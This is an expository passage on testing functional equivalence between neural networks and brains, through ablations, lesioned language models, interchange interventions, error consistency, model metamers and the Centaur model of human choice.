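Even a perfect match in activity doesn't show that either system uses the matching information to do its task. To test this, an experimenter has to change part of the system and see what happens to its behaviour. The simplest change is an ablation, which removes or silences the part.

### What an ablation can show

An ordinary ablation tests only whether a part is *necessary* for a task. If the system can no longer do the task after losing the part, the part was necessary, at least in that system and under those conditions. A set of parts is *sufficient* if it can still do the task after the experimenter silences everything else.

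Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested sufficiency as well. For each of ten tasks they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections that can do the task alone. In one task, a language model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with "are". To test a circuit, they ran the model on this phrase but gave every connection outside the circuit the activity it has for "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The circuit's score is

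$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}.$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's preference for the right verb, $m_\varnothing$ is its preference when every connection carries the altered phrase, and $m_C$ is its preference when only the circuit carries the original phrase. If $m$ is 0.8, $m_\varnothing$ is −0.6 and $m_C$ is 0.6, then $F = 1.2/1.4 \approx 0.86$. Hanna and colleagues required $F$ to be at least 0.85, and for this task an average of 0.71 per cent of a model's connections was enough.

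Ablations can also help separate mechanisms. If damage spoils long division but spares counting, the result is a *single dissociation*. It may only mean that long division is harder. Suppose both tasks draw on the same 100 cells, and long division needs 80 of them while counting needs 30. Losing half the cells stops long division and leaves counting intact. No amount of damage to those cells could stop counting and spare long division, so researchers look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage elsewhere has that opposite effect.

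Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks are done by different procedures. The carrying machine computes 27 + 35 and 12 + 16 by the same procedure, from the same small table. Corrupting the table's entry for 7 + 5 spoils the first sum but not the second, while corrupting the entry for 2 + 6 does the opposite. This happens because each sum depends on a single entry that the other doesn't use.

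A part can also do a job without being necessary for it if other parts do the same job. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network in which three units relay a signal and two others relay a full copy of it. Removing any one of the five changes nothing, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a real case, a unit in a language model that separates function words such as "the" from content words such as "dog". Ablating the unit hardly changed the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same distinction. The paper's remedy is to remove the distinction from all of them at once.

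Compensation occurs when the rest of the system changes what it does after the damage. A brain may do this over months. In a language model, later layers can make up for a loss in earlier ones while processing the same sentence, which researchers call self-repair. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating random units lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and attributes this to self-repair. But the units may have contributed little in the first place, and a small drop in accuracy would fit either explanation.

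The opposite error is to credit a part with a job that it only supports. Cutting the carrying machine's power cable stops all addition, though the cable does no arithmetic. Testing the machine's other abilities helps to catch this error, because cutting the cable stops those too.

### Ways of silencing a unit

Silencing a neuron usually means stopping it from passing on its signals. In an artificial network, later units still need a number as input, so the experimenter has to choose one. An invented network with two units shows how much this choice matters. The network answers "cat" if the units' sum is above 20 and "dog" otherwise. Unit A is always 10. Unit B is 12 for cats and 8 for dogs, so the intact network is always right.

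| | Set to zero | Set to its average | Set to its value for the other animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | Always "dog" | No change | No change |
| Unit B | Always "dog" | Always "dog" | Every answer reversed |

Only unit B carries information about the picture, but setting each unit to zero makes them look equally important. Hanna and colleagues warn that zero may be far outside a unit's normal range, so the damage this causes may have little to do with the unit's job. Using the unit's average value is usually safer, though the unit may never take that value either. The third method, *activation patching*, uses a value the unit has for some other input.

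Zero is still the right choice for some purposes. Hintze and Adami use it because it comes closest to deleting the unit from the network. For a comparison with an animal, the best choice is whichever most resembles what the experimenter did to the animal's cells.

### The test for equivalence

If a candidate works as its target does, ablating corresponding parts should produce the same change in behaviour, and ablating parts that don't correspond should not. Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in the target's behaviour after the loss of part $i$, and $\Delta'_j$ for the change in the candidate's behaviour after the loss of part $j$. If the mapping pairs part $i$ with part $\pi(i)$, the test requires

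$$\Delta_i \approx \Delta'_{\pi(i)} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_i \not\approx \Delta'_j \ \text{ for } j \neq \pi(i).$$

The second condition is needed because the first can be met too easily. If every lesion makes an animal slightly slower and every ablation makes the model slightly slower, the first condition holds however the researcher pairs the parts. The test works best on parts whose loss has distinctive effects, and it can't distinguish two parts of the target whose loss has the same effect.

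### Silencing cells in courting flies

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, used the first condition to train their candidate. Their target was a group of cells that carry signals from a male fruit fly's visual system to its central brain. There are at least 57 types of these cells, and earlier work had linked some of them to particular behaviours, such as escaping from an approaching object.

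They silenced 23 types genetically, one at a time except in two of the 23 genetic lines, which each silenced a pair. Then they recorded each male's movements and song as he courted a female, in 459 pairs of flies, 75 of which included a normal male. Males without working LC10a cells often failed to start chasing, while males without working LC6 or LC26 cells chased more persistently than usual. No single loss had as much effect as blindness, which suggested that many types together guide courtship.

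The candidate is a network with three stages. The first receives reconstructed images of what the male saw over roughly the previous 300 milliseconds. The second has 23 units, one for each silenced cell type. The third turns their activity into six predictions: the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the probabilities of three kinds of song. Only the second stage is mapped to the fly's cells.

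Cowley and colleagues assigned the units to cell types arbitrarily before training. In *knockout training*, they set a cell type's unit to zero whenever an example came from a male with that type silenced. Suppose that only LPLC1 cells signal the female's size, and that males adjust their speed to it. Males without working LPLC1 cells won't adjust their speed to her size, but if another unit in the network also carried that information, the network would wrongly predict that they do. Training therefore pushes information about size into the LPLC1 unit and out of the others. In simulations where the researchers knew the right answer, the method recovered the activity and role of every cell type whose loss changed behaviour, though it can't recover the role of a type whose loss doesn't affect behaviour.

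The trained network predicted the males' movements and song on three-second stretches of recording left out of training. It also predicted how average behaviour differed among the 23 groups of silenced males, with significant correlations for forward speed and for one kind of song. It did better than networks trained with random units or no units switched off, but those networks had no information about which cells each male lacked, so they were easy to beat at predicting the effects of silencing. Because the network had trained on all 23 kinds of silencing, the held-out stretches did not test whether it could predict the effects of a new one. A harder test would be to silence two cell types together, which Cowley and colleagues suggest as a next step.

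### What a free mapping gains and gives up

Cowley and colleagues then recorded from five of the cell types while a male, with his head held still, walked on a ball and watched a screen. Although the network had trained only on behaviour, each unit predicted its own cell type's responses to an artificial female, with an average noise-corrected $R^2$ of about 0.35. Networks trained in other ways did worse.

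The average covers the 27 of 45 combinations of cell type and film in which the cells responded reliably. The score ignores differences in average level, scale and sign, so a unit whose activity fell whenever its cells' activity rose could score as well as one whose activity rose with theirs. Cowley and colleagues had not expected an exact match, because a restrained male watching a screen is in a different state from a courting one. This difference may well explain part of the gap, but errors in the model would too, and these recordings can't separate the two.

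When the researchers dropped the one-to-one pairing and predicted each cell type from a weighted sum of all 23 units, the held-out $R^2$ rose to about 0.65. The units together therefore carry much more information about each cell type than its paired unit does alone. The network seems to contain much of the right visual information, but the information is distributed differently among its units than among the fly's cells.

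The free mapping loses the one-to-one match between units and cell types that made the ablations meaningful. Suppose the best prediction for LC11 is half the LC11 unit's activity plus a third of the LC15 unit's. Silencing LC11 in a fly then no longer corresponds to switching off any one unit, and switching off both would also remove most of LC15. The weights also come from neural recordings, so the prediction is no longer based on behaviour alone. The 0.35 is therefore the relevant figure for the claim that a particular unit does a particular cell type's job. The 0.65, like the regression scores of vision networks, is evidence about shared information. It could become evidence about function if removing the weighted sum from the network changed behaviour the way it changes in males without LC11.

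Cowley and colleagues also silenced combinations of units, which is hard to do with cells in a living fly. They set the silenced units to their average activity rather than zero, because they found that zero hid subtler contributions. Switching off one unit at a time made little or no difference to the predictions for normal males. They then removed units cumulatively, always choosing the one whose loss did the least harm. When the artificial female changed only in size, they could switch off ten units without changing the predicted forward speed, so the other 13 were sufficient. Switching off those 13 instead caused a large deficit, so they were also necessary as a group, though perhaps not individually.

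They conclude that combinations of cell types drive courtship, including types that also help with escape. A wiring diagram of the fly brain lends some support, since 55.6 per cent of the neuron types that receive signals from these cells receive them from two or more of the cell types. The diagram came from a female, however, so it may lack connections that matter for male courtship. In the experiments on living males, a male without working LC9 cells spends much less time near the female, so he sees less of her. Some changes in his behaviour may therefore come from the different view and not directly from the loss of LC9 function.

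### A fly model built from a wiring diagram

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took their mapping from anatomy. Their model has a unit for each of about 127,400 neurons in a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, so every unit corresponds to a known cell from the start. All units follow the same equations:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g.$$

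A neuron's voltage $v$ rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires if $v$ reaches −45. Each incoming spike changes the input $g$ by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons, upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The input fades with a time constant $\tau_s$ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows with a time constant $\tau_m$ of 20. A single spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses therefore raises the voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts, and it would take about 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter, and the model has no training stage.

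Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then activated each of the 200 most sugar-responsive neurons in the model to see which could make MN9 fire. They also silenced each one while the model received a sugar signal, and counted it as required if MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth. They found 47 neurons that could each make MN9 fire, of which 14 were also required. Silencing usually had more effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a stronger signal activates backup routes.

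To check the predictions about activation, they used light to switch on 106 cell types in living flies:

| | Proboscis segment lifted | No movement |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. But most cell types don't move the proboscis, so always predicting "no movement" would have been correct for 92. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent without this screen.

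They tested silencing on a smaller scale. The model predicted that flies need six particular neurons for a normal response to water, and for five of the six, silencing the neuron reduced the response. The model also predicted that five other neurons would not matter, which was correct for four of them.

Some of the successful predictions were not obvious. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste cells, called Ir94e, attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these cells would instead suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. A separate test on grooming involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons that connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. Counting direct connections would not have led to that prediction, but recordings confirmed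 it.

Some of the model's failures seem to come from its simplifications. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model doesn't reproduce this response. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and because every neuron in the model is silent at rest, there is no inhibition to lift. The model also fails for another cell type, Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

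Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. In the screen, they checked only whether MN9 fired at all. Their evidence supports a claim about which neurons matter for two simple behaviours, not the much stronger claim that someone has uploaded a fly.

### Lesioned language models

A language model has no anatomy to match with the brain's, so researchers have to find candidate parts by their activity. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, ranked the units by how selectively they responded to sentences, and set the top 1 per cent or fewer to zero.

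Across ten models, ablating 0.125 per cent of the units, chosen for their selectivity, lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. After selective units were ablated, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were ablated.

The random control shows that the amount of damage doesn't explain the result. Hanna and colleagues object that the damage may have hit a few *outlier* units, whose activity can be 20 times that of others in the same layer. Disturbing these units ruins a model regardless of their role in language. The selection method partly guards against this, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by the difference in activity divided by its variability, so a highly active unit doesn't automatically rank high. But they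 didn't match the random units to the selected ones for level of activity, so the objection remains open. A later study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablated units that responded to particular points of grammar. Performance fell by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units.

Damage confined to the language areas of the brain impairs language but leaves arithmetic, reasoning and the understanding of other people's beliefs largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such dissociation. A model without its language units can't do any task, because every task is given to it in words. The models therefore fail the test for equivalence on everything except language. This may be due more to their accepting only text than to their internal organisation, and a model that also accepts pictures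 would allow a fairer test.

Hanna and colleagues found mixed evidence for a separate language network in language models. If one existed, circuits for different grammatical tasks should share many connections, but they shared little more with one another than with circuits for reasoning or factual recall. However, a circuit for one grammatical task did better on other grammatical tasks than on the reasoning and factual ones, so grammatical tasks may share some machinery.

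Several studies in 2026 compared lesioned models with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that lesions aimed at particular types of aphasia produced more aphasia-like errors than random lesions of the same size. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) scored damaged models on a clinical test of aphasia. They found that some lesions produced symptoms closer to particular human types than others did, but that the models' patterns of symptoms were qualitatively different from those of human patients. They suggest that aphasia depends heavily on how a system learned and processes language, rather than being what any damaged language system would show.

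*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a model that names pictures. Different lesions reproduced the mixtures of errors that different stroke survivors make, including the full error profiles of individual patients. The main exception was that the model substituted similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat", far less often than the patients who mostly make that error.

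The two results are compatible because the picture-naming study covers single words while Roll and colleagues used a broader test. But searching through many lesions for one that matches a patient is also easier than predicting which lesion will match. A held-out test would use the lesion that best matches a patient's naming errors to predict that patient's errors in conversation.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) tries to connect damage in language models to damage in human brains. It uses a statistical model, built from patients' data, that predicts the location of a brain lesion from the errors the lesion causes. The paper applies this model to the errors of lesioned language models and compares each predicted brain lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. This tests whether human-like errors correspond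 to plausible locations in the human brain. But the comparison doesn't use the location of the damage inside the language model, so even a good match would not show that the damaged parts correspond.

### Swapping values instead of removing them

An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it represents. An *interchange intervention* tests what a part represents by replacing its activity with the activity it has for a different input. It extends activation patching by using an explicit algorithm to predict the result of each swap.

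Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and we hypothesize that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. To test this, we can run the network on (4, 5, 9) and record the activity of the part that supposedly holds $S$, which should represent 9. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace that part's activity with the recorded activity. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

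Other answers would suggest other hypotheses. If the part holds $y + z$, the network will print 1 + 14 = 15. If it holds only $x$, the answer will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network doesn't use the part at all, the answer will stay 6. Setting the part to zero would have spoiled the sum whenever the network used the part, without showing what the part was for. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of answers that the algorithm predicts correctly is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

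If the algorithm predicts the result of every allowed intervention, it is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines causal abstraction as a mapping from the network's variables onto the algorithm's that preserves their causal relationships, and notes that more than one such mapping may exist.

Swaps like these are easy in a network but very hard in a brain, where the experimenter would have to reproduce a recorded pattern in exactly the same cells. Studies of people rely mostly on natural injuries and on magnetic stimulation, which is much coarser. For now, interchange interventions are better for finding out how a candidate works than for comparing it directly with its target.

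### When any algorithm fits

A network may spread $S$ over many units, each of which also carries other information. Researchers therefore look for an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible change of coordinates that gathers $S$ in one place. They apply $\phi$ to the activity of a whole layer, swap the coordinates that stand for $S$, and transform the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\left(\left[\phi(h_{\text{source}})\right]_{S},\ \left[\phi(h_{\text{base}})\right]_{\text{rest}}\right).$$

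The first term takes the coordinates for $S$ from the run on (4, 5, 9), and the second takes the remaining coordinates from the run on (1, 2, 3). Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method can support almost any conclusion. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that does the same task, under these assumptions:

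- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity can produce any given output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly. In the adding example, the activity still identifies $x$, $y$ and $z$, whatever the network does with them, so a flexible enough map can compute $S$ from them by itself. After the swap, the map can produce a pattern of activity that makes the network print 12. The map would then be doing the addition that the researcher credits to the network.

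Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one experiment, language models read short texts about two people and had to supply a missing name. In one text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi hands it over, so the missing name is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps approached a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned.

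That favours linear maps, but it doesn't fully justify them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a large pretrained language model that holds a causal variable in non-linear form, although small networks sometimes do. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss such cases, but allowing any map would make their claims impossible to refute.

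Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on held-out sentences with different names. Its accuracy fell sharply. The map had learned to handle the names it was trained on, whereas the algorithm it was supposed to reveal works for any two names.

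## Behavioural predictions that could fail

Experimenters can rarely intervene inside a human brain, but they can easily give a person and a network the same task and compare the answers. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the two mechanisms do the same job if something else could also have produced the match.

Equal accuracy shows little, because systems of very different designs can reach it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could therefore sort the pictures by traces the camera leaves in them. It would agree with people on most such photographs without using any of the features people use, but it would mistake a lion photographed with a phone for a pet.

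The lion picture is a good test because it differs from the pictures the network learned from and the two explanations predict different answers. As with the mapping, researchers should settle the predictions before they see the result. The fly model's prediction about Ir94e taste cells was also a good test, because it contradicted earlier work.

### Errors on the same pictures

If two systems use the same procedure, they should tend to make errors on the same items. Accuracy can't test this prediction because it only measures how many errors each system makes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this overlap with *error consistency*, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate systems will show by chance.

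Suppose systems $i$ and $j$ are right on fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the items. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i\,p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

of the items. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two systems are each right on 90 per cent of 1,000 pictures, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.81 + 0.01). If they agree on 91 per cent, then $\kappa = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. Each system makes 100 errors, and 55 of them fall on the same pictures, whereas chance would give 10. Even with 91 per cent agreement, each system gets 45 pictures wrong that the other gets right.

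Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to ten people and a set of convolutional networks. In the hardest experiment, everyone sorted 1,280 pictures in which an object had the shape of one thing and the surface texture of another. The average scores were:

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
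| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is the recurrent network that regression sometimes failed to distinguish from a ResNet in Han and colleagues' experiment. Its designers had called it the best current model of the primate visual pathway, largely because it predicted brain activity well. But its errors were no more similar to people's errors than an ordinary feedforward network's were, and they were very similar to that network's errors.

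The human score of 0.331 is the right standard because a score of zero doesn't always mean that two systems work differently. Two copies of the same procedure would also score zero if their errors were all random. People's errors are partly systematic, and these networks reproduced little of that pattern.

Small differences between networks mean much less. For two equally accurate systems with unrelated errors, about 95 per cent of scores fall within $2/\sqrt{n}$ of zero, where $n$ is the number of items. This range is about 0.06 either side of zero for 1,280 pictures and 0.16 for the 160 line drawings in another of the experiments. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a later benchmark of this kind by resampling its data 10,000 times. People still agreed more with one another than networks agreed with people, but the networks' confidence intervals overlapped,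 so the benchmark doesn't show which networks are most like people.

Unequal accuracy also limits the score. People were right on 75 per cent of silhouettes and networks on 54 per cent. On at least 21 per cent of the pictures, then, one must be right and the other wrong, so their score cannot exceed 0.56. The score also ignores which wrong answers they give, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a chair count as agreeing.

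### Pictures on which models disagree

Accurate models give the same answer to most ordinary test pictures, so these pictures are a poor way to choose between them. Golan and colleagues instead used a computer to create *controversial stimuli*, pictures that two models classify differently, so at least one model must fail to predict people's answers.

To find a picture that model A calls a 7 and model B calls a 3, the computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score

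$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\ 1 - p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1 - p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability model A gives to a 7 being present. The models rate each digit separately, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7, the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues accepted pictures that scored at least 0.75.

They compared nine models of digit recognition, using 100 ordinary handwritten digits and 20 such pictures for each of the 36 pairs of models. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each picture. A model's score was the average correlation between its ratings and each person's. A second experiment compared seven models of object recognition with 60 people's ratings of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

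When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about a picture, it usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. The best digit model was *generative*: it learns what pictures of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for a given picture. A model trained partly in this way also did best on objects. But in both experiments, other people's average ratings predicted a person's answers better than any model did.

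The winning models also did worse than some ordinary classifiers on natural pictures. Overall rankings therefore depend on the mix of pictures, and in the digit experiment controversial pictures outnumbered natural ones by seven to one. Golan and colleagues point out that the true model should have come first on both kinds. The results are good evidence against all the models tested, but only suggestive evidence that human vision is generative.

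### Pictures and sounds that only the model treats as alike

Vision scientists call two lights *metamers* if they differ physically but look identical, as lights do when they produce the same three cone signals. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage in response to a natural picture, then started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced almost the same activity at that stage.

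The network's later stages depend only on that activity, so the network gives the new picture the same label as the original. If the network ignores only differences that people ignore, people should also recognise the new picture. This test is more lenient than the one for coloured lights, because the two pictures may look different as long as people put them in the same category.

People sorted the pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They did well on metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell stage by stage and was near chance by the last one. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, five of which were trained on larger collections of pictures. Two networks that recognise spoken words failed in the same way, and many of their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

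Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause. Networks trained without category labels failed too, and so did networks trained to rely less on texture. *Adversarial training*, which teaches a network to give the same answer despite small changes chosen to fool it, helped more. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural pictures.

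Other networks also mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. Each network seems to ignore its own set of differences. Perhaps each person does too, in which case the failures wouldn't show a difference between people and machines. Nobody can check this directly, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design removed many of these peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them.

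A defender could also object that people never meet such noise-like pictures in daily life. That is a fair reason to limit the claim to photographs, but the limited claim is much narrower than "sees as people do". How well a network predicted brain activity was a poor predictor of its result on this test. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that a network sees as people do, because a system that copies every pixel and recognises nothing would pass.

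### Pictures that drive chosen neurons

Experimenters can also use a network to design a picture that should have a specific effect on an animal's brain, and then show the animal the picture. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this with V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, describes the set-up. Three macaques saw 640 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, and the researchers built a model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet. A computer then generated new pictures, some to make one site as active as possible and others to make one site active while keeping its neighbours quiet.

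The new pictures pushed activity at chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. Bashivan and colleagues also achieved more independent control of whole groups of sites than anyone had before, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

This is a demanding prediction, because the researchers name the site and the direction of the effect beforehand, and the pictures look unlike those used to build the model. But it tests whether the model can predict what excites a site, not whether the brain produces the response by the same steps. An accurate table of pictures and responses would also succeed. So a network can be used to control V4 and still fail the metamer test, because it can contain the information that drives a neuron but discard, at a later stage, something people need to recognise the object.

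*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 study, tested a model's predictions about which changes to a picture leave a neuron's response intact. For each neuron, the researchers took the picture predicted to excite it most and generated varied versions that should excite it too. As a control, they changed the original picture in random directions, by a smaller amount than in the varied versions. The neurons responded to these controls only 55 per cent as strongly, on average, as to the varied versions. A general preference for similar pictures would not explain this difference, so the model had identified particular changes that the neurons tolerate. The result concerns single neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, whereas people failed to recognise metamers generated from the late stages of networks.

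### Benchmarks or controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that researchers have relied on the wrong kind of test. They identify three findings behind the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision: the networks classify photographs most accurately, best predict people's errors, and best predict brain activity. All three findings are usually based on responses to sets of pictures in which many features vary together. A network can predict such responses from a feature that people don't use, as the pet detector could.

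A psychological experiment changes one feature and holds the others fixed. If people name an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict, a model of human vision should do the same. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by many such experiments, and argue that deep networks account for almost none of the existing psychological findings.

In one of the replies published alongside the article, DiCarlo, Schrimpf and colleagues object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering better ones, and avoid the public benchmarks that would allow a comparison. This is a strong argument about which model to use today, but a much weaker defence of functional equivalence, because the best available model can still work differently from the biological system it models.

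Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that networks are "a language for expressing computational hypotheses", so one network's failure doesn't refute the others. That seems right, and the digit experiment supports it, since the generative model did much better than most of its rivals. But by the same reasoning, a good score for one network is no evidence that deep networks in general work as the brain does.

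Other replies accept more of the criticism. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks' strategies match people's less well as networks grow. They propose better data and learning algorithms. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks fail to capture much of what psychologists have discovered about perception. They would keep deep learning but use tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action.

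In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will play an important part in modelling vision and deny wanting to abandon them. The remaining dispute is about the purpose of models. Bowers and colleagues think researchers should build them to explain vision rather than to predict data.

The two sides could settle part of their disagreement by adding controlled experiments to the benchmarks. A network could then earn points for responding to shape or being fooled by an illusion, as well as for naming photographs. Benchmark creators would still have to withhold some experiments, because designers could otherwise train a network to reproduce each known result separately.

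### Centaur

The same dispute has since arisen on a larger scale over Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, which gave them more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. To build Centaur, they kept the 70 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters to predict what each person chose next.

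They scored predictions by the average *negative log-likelihood*,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, and a score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64 per cent.

| Held-out test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
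|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story for a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also did well when flying carpets replaced the spaceships in the story of a well-known task, and in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

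These are real held-out tests, but they differ in how far they depart from the training data. The carpet task has the same structure as the spaceship task. For the gambling task, Centaur had trained on versions with two options and with more than three, so three options fell between familiar cases. The specialised model's settings came only from a two-option task. The logical reasoning task departs furthest from the training data, but its score is hard to interpret. Its questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers per question, for which guessing scores 1.61. If the experiment kept all five, Centaur scored better than Llama but no better than guessing.

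Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play whole games, feeding its own choices back into it. This is harder than predicting the next choice, because the model can't rely on a person's earlier choices. In one gambling game it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another test it predicted people's choices correctly 64 per cent of the time, but an artificial player's choices only 35 per cent. A model that could imitate any pattern equally well should have done better on the artificial player.

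The dispute came to centre on the spaceship game. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other rocket's planet 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose rocket A makes its rare trip to rocket B's usual planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take A again, while one who plans will switch to B, which is more likely to return to that planet. People vary between these strategies, and Centaur's simulated players showed a similar spread.

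Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that none of this shows that Centaur chooses as people do. Its training rewarded it for matching human choices, so one would expect a match whatever its internal workings. They also tested five language models without that training on the spaceship game. They gave each model a description of the task and its rewards, then estimated its probabilities from 150 repeated answers to each of 300 decisions. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

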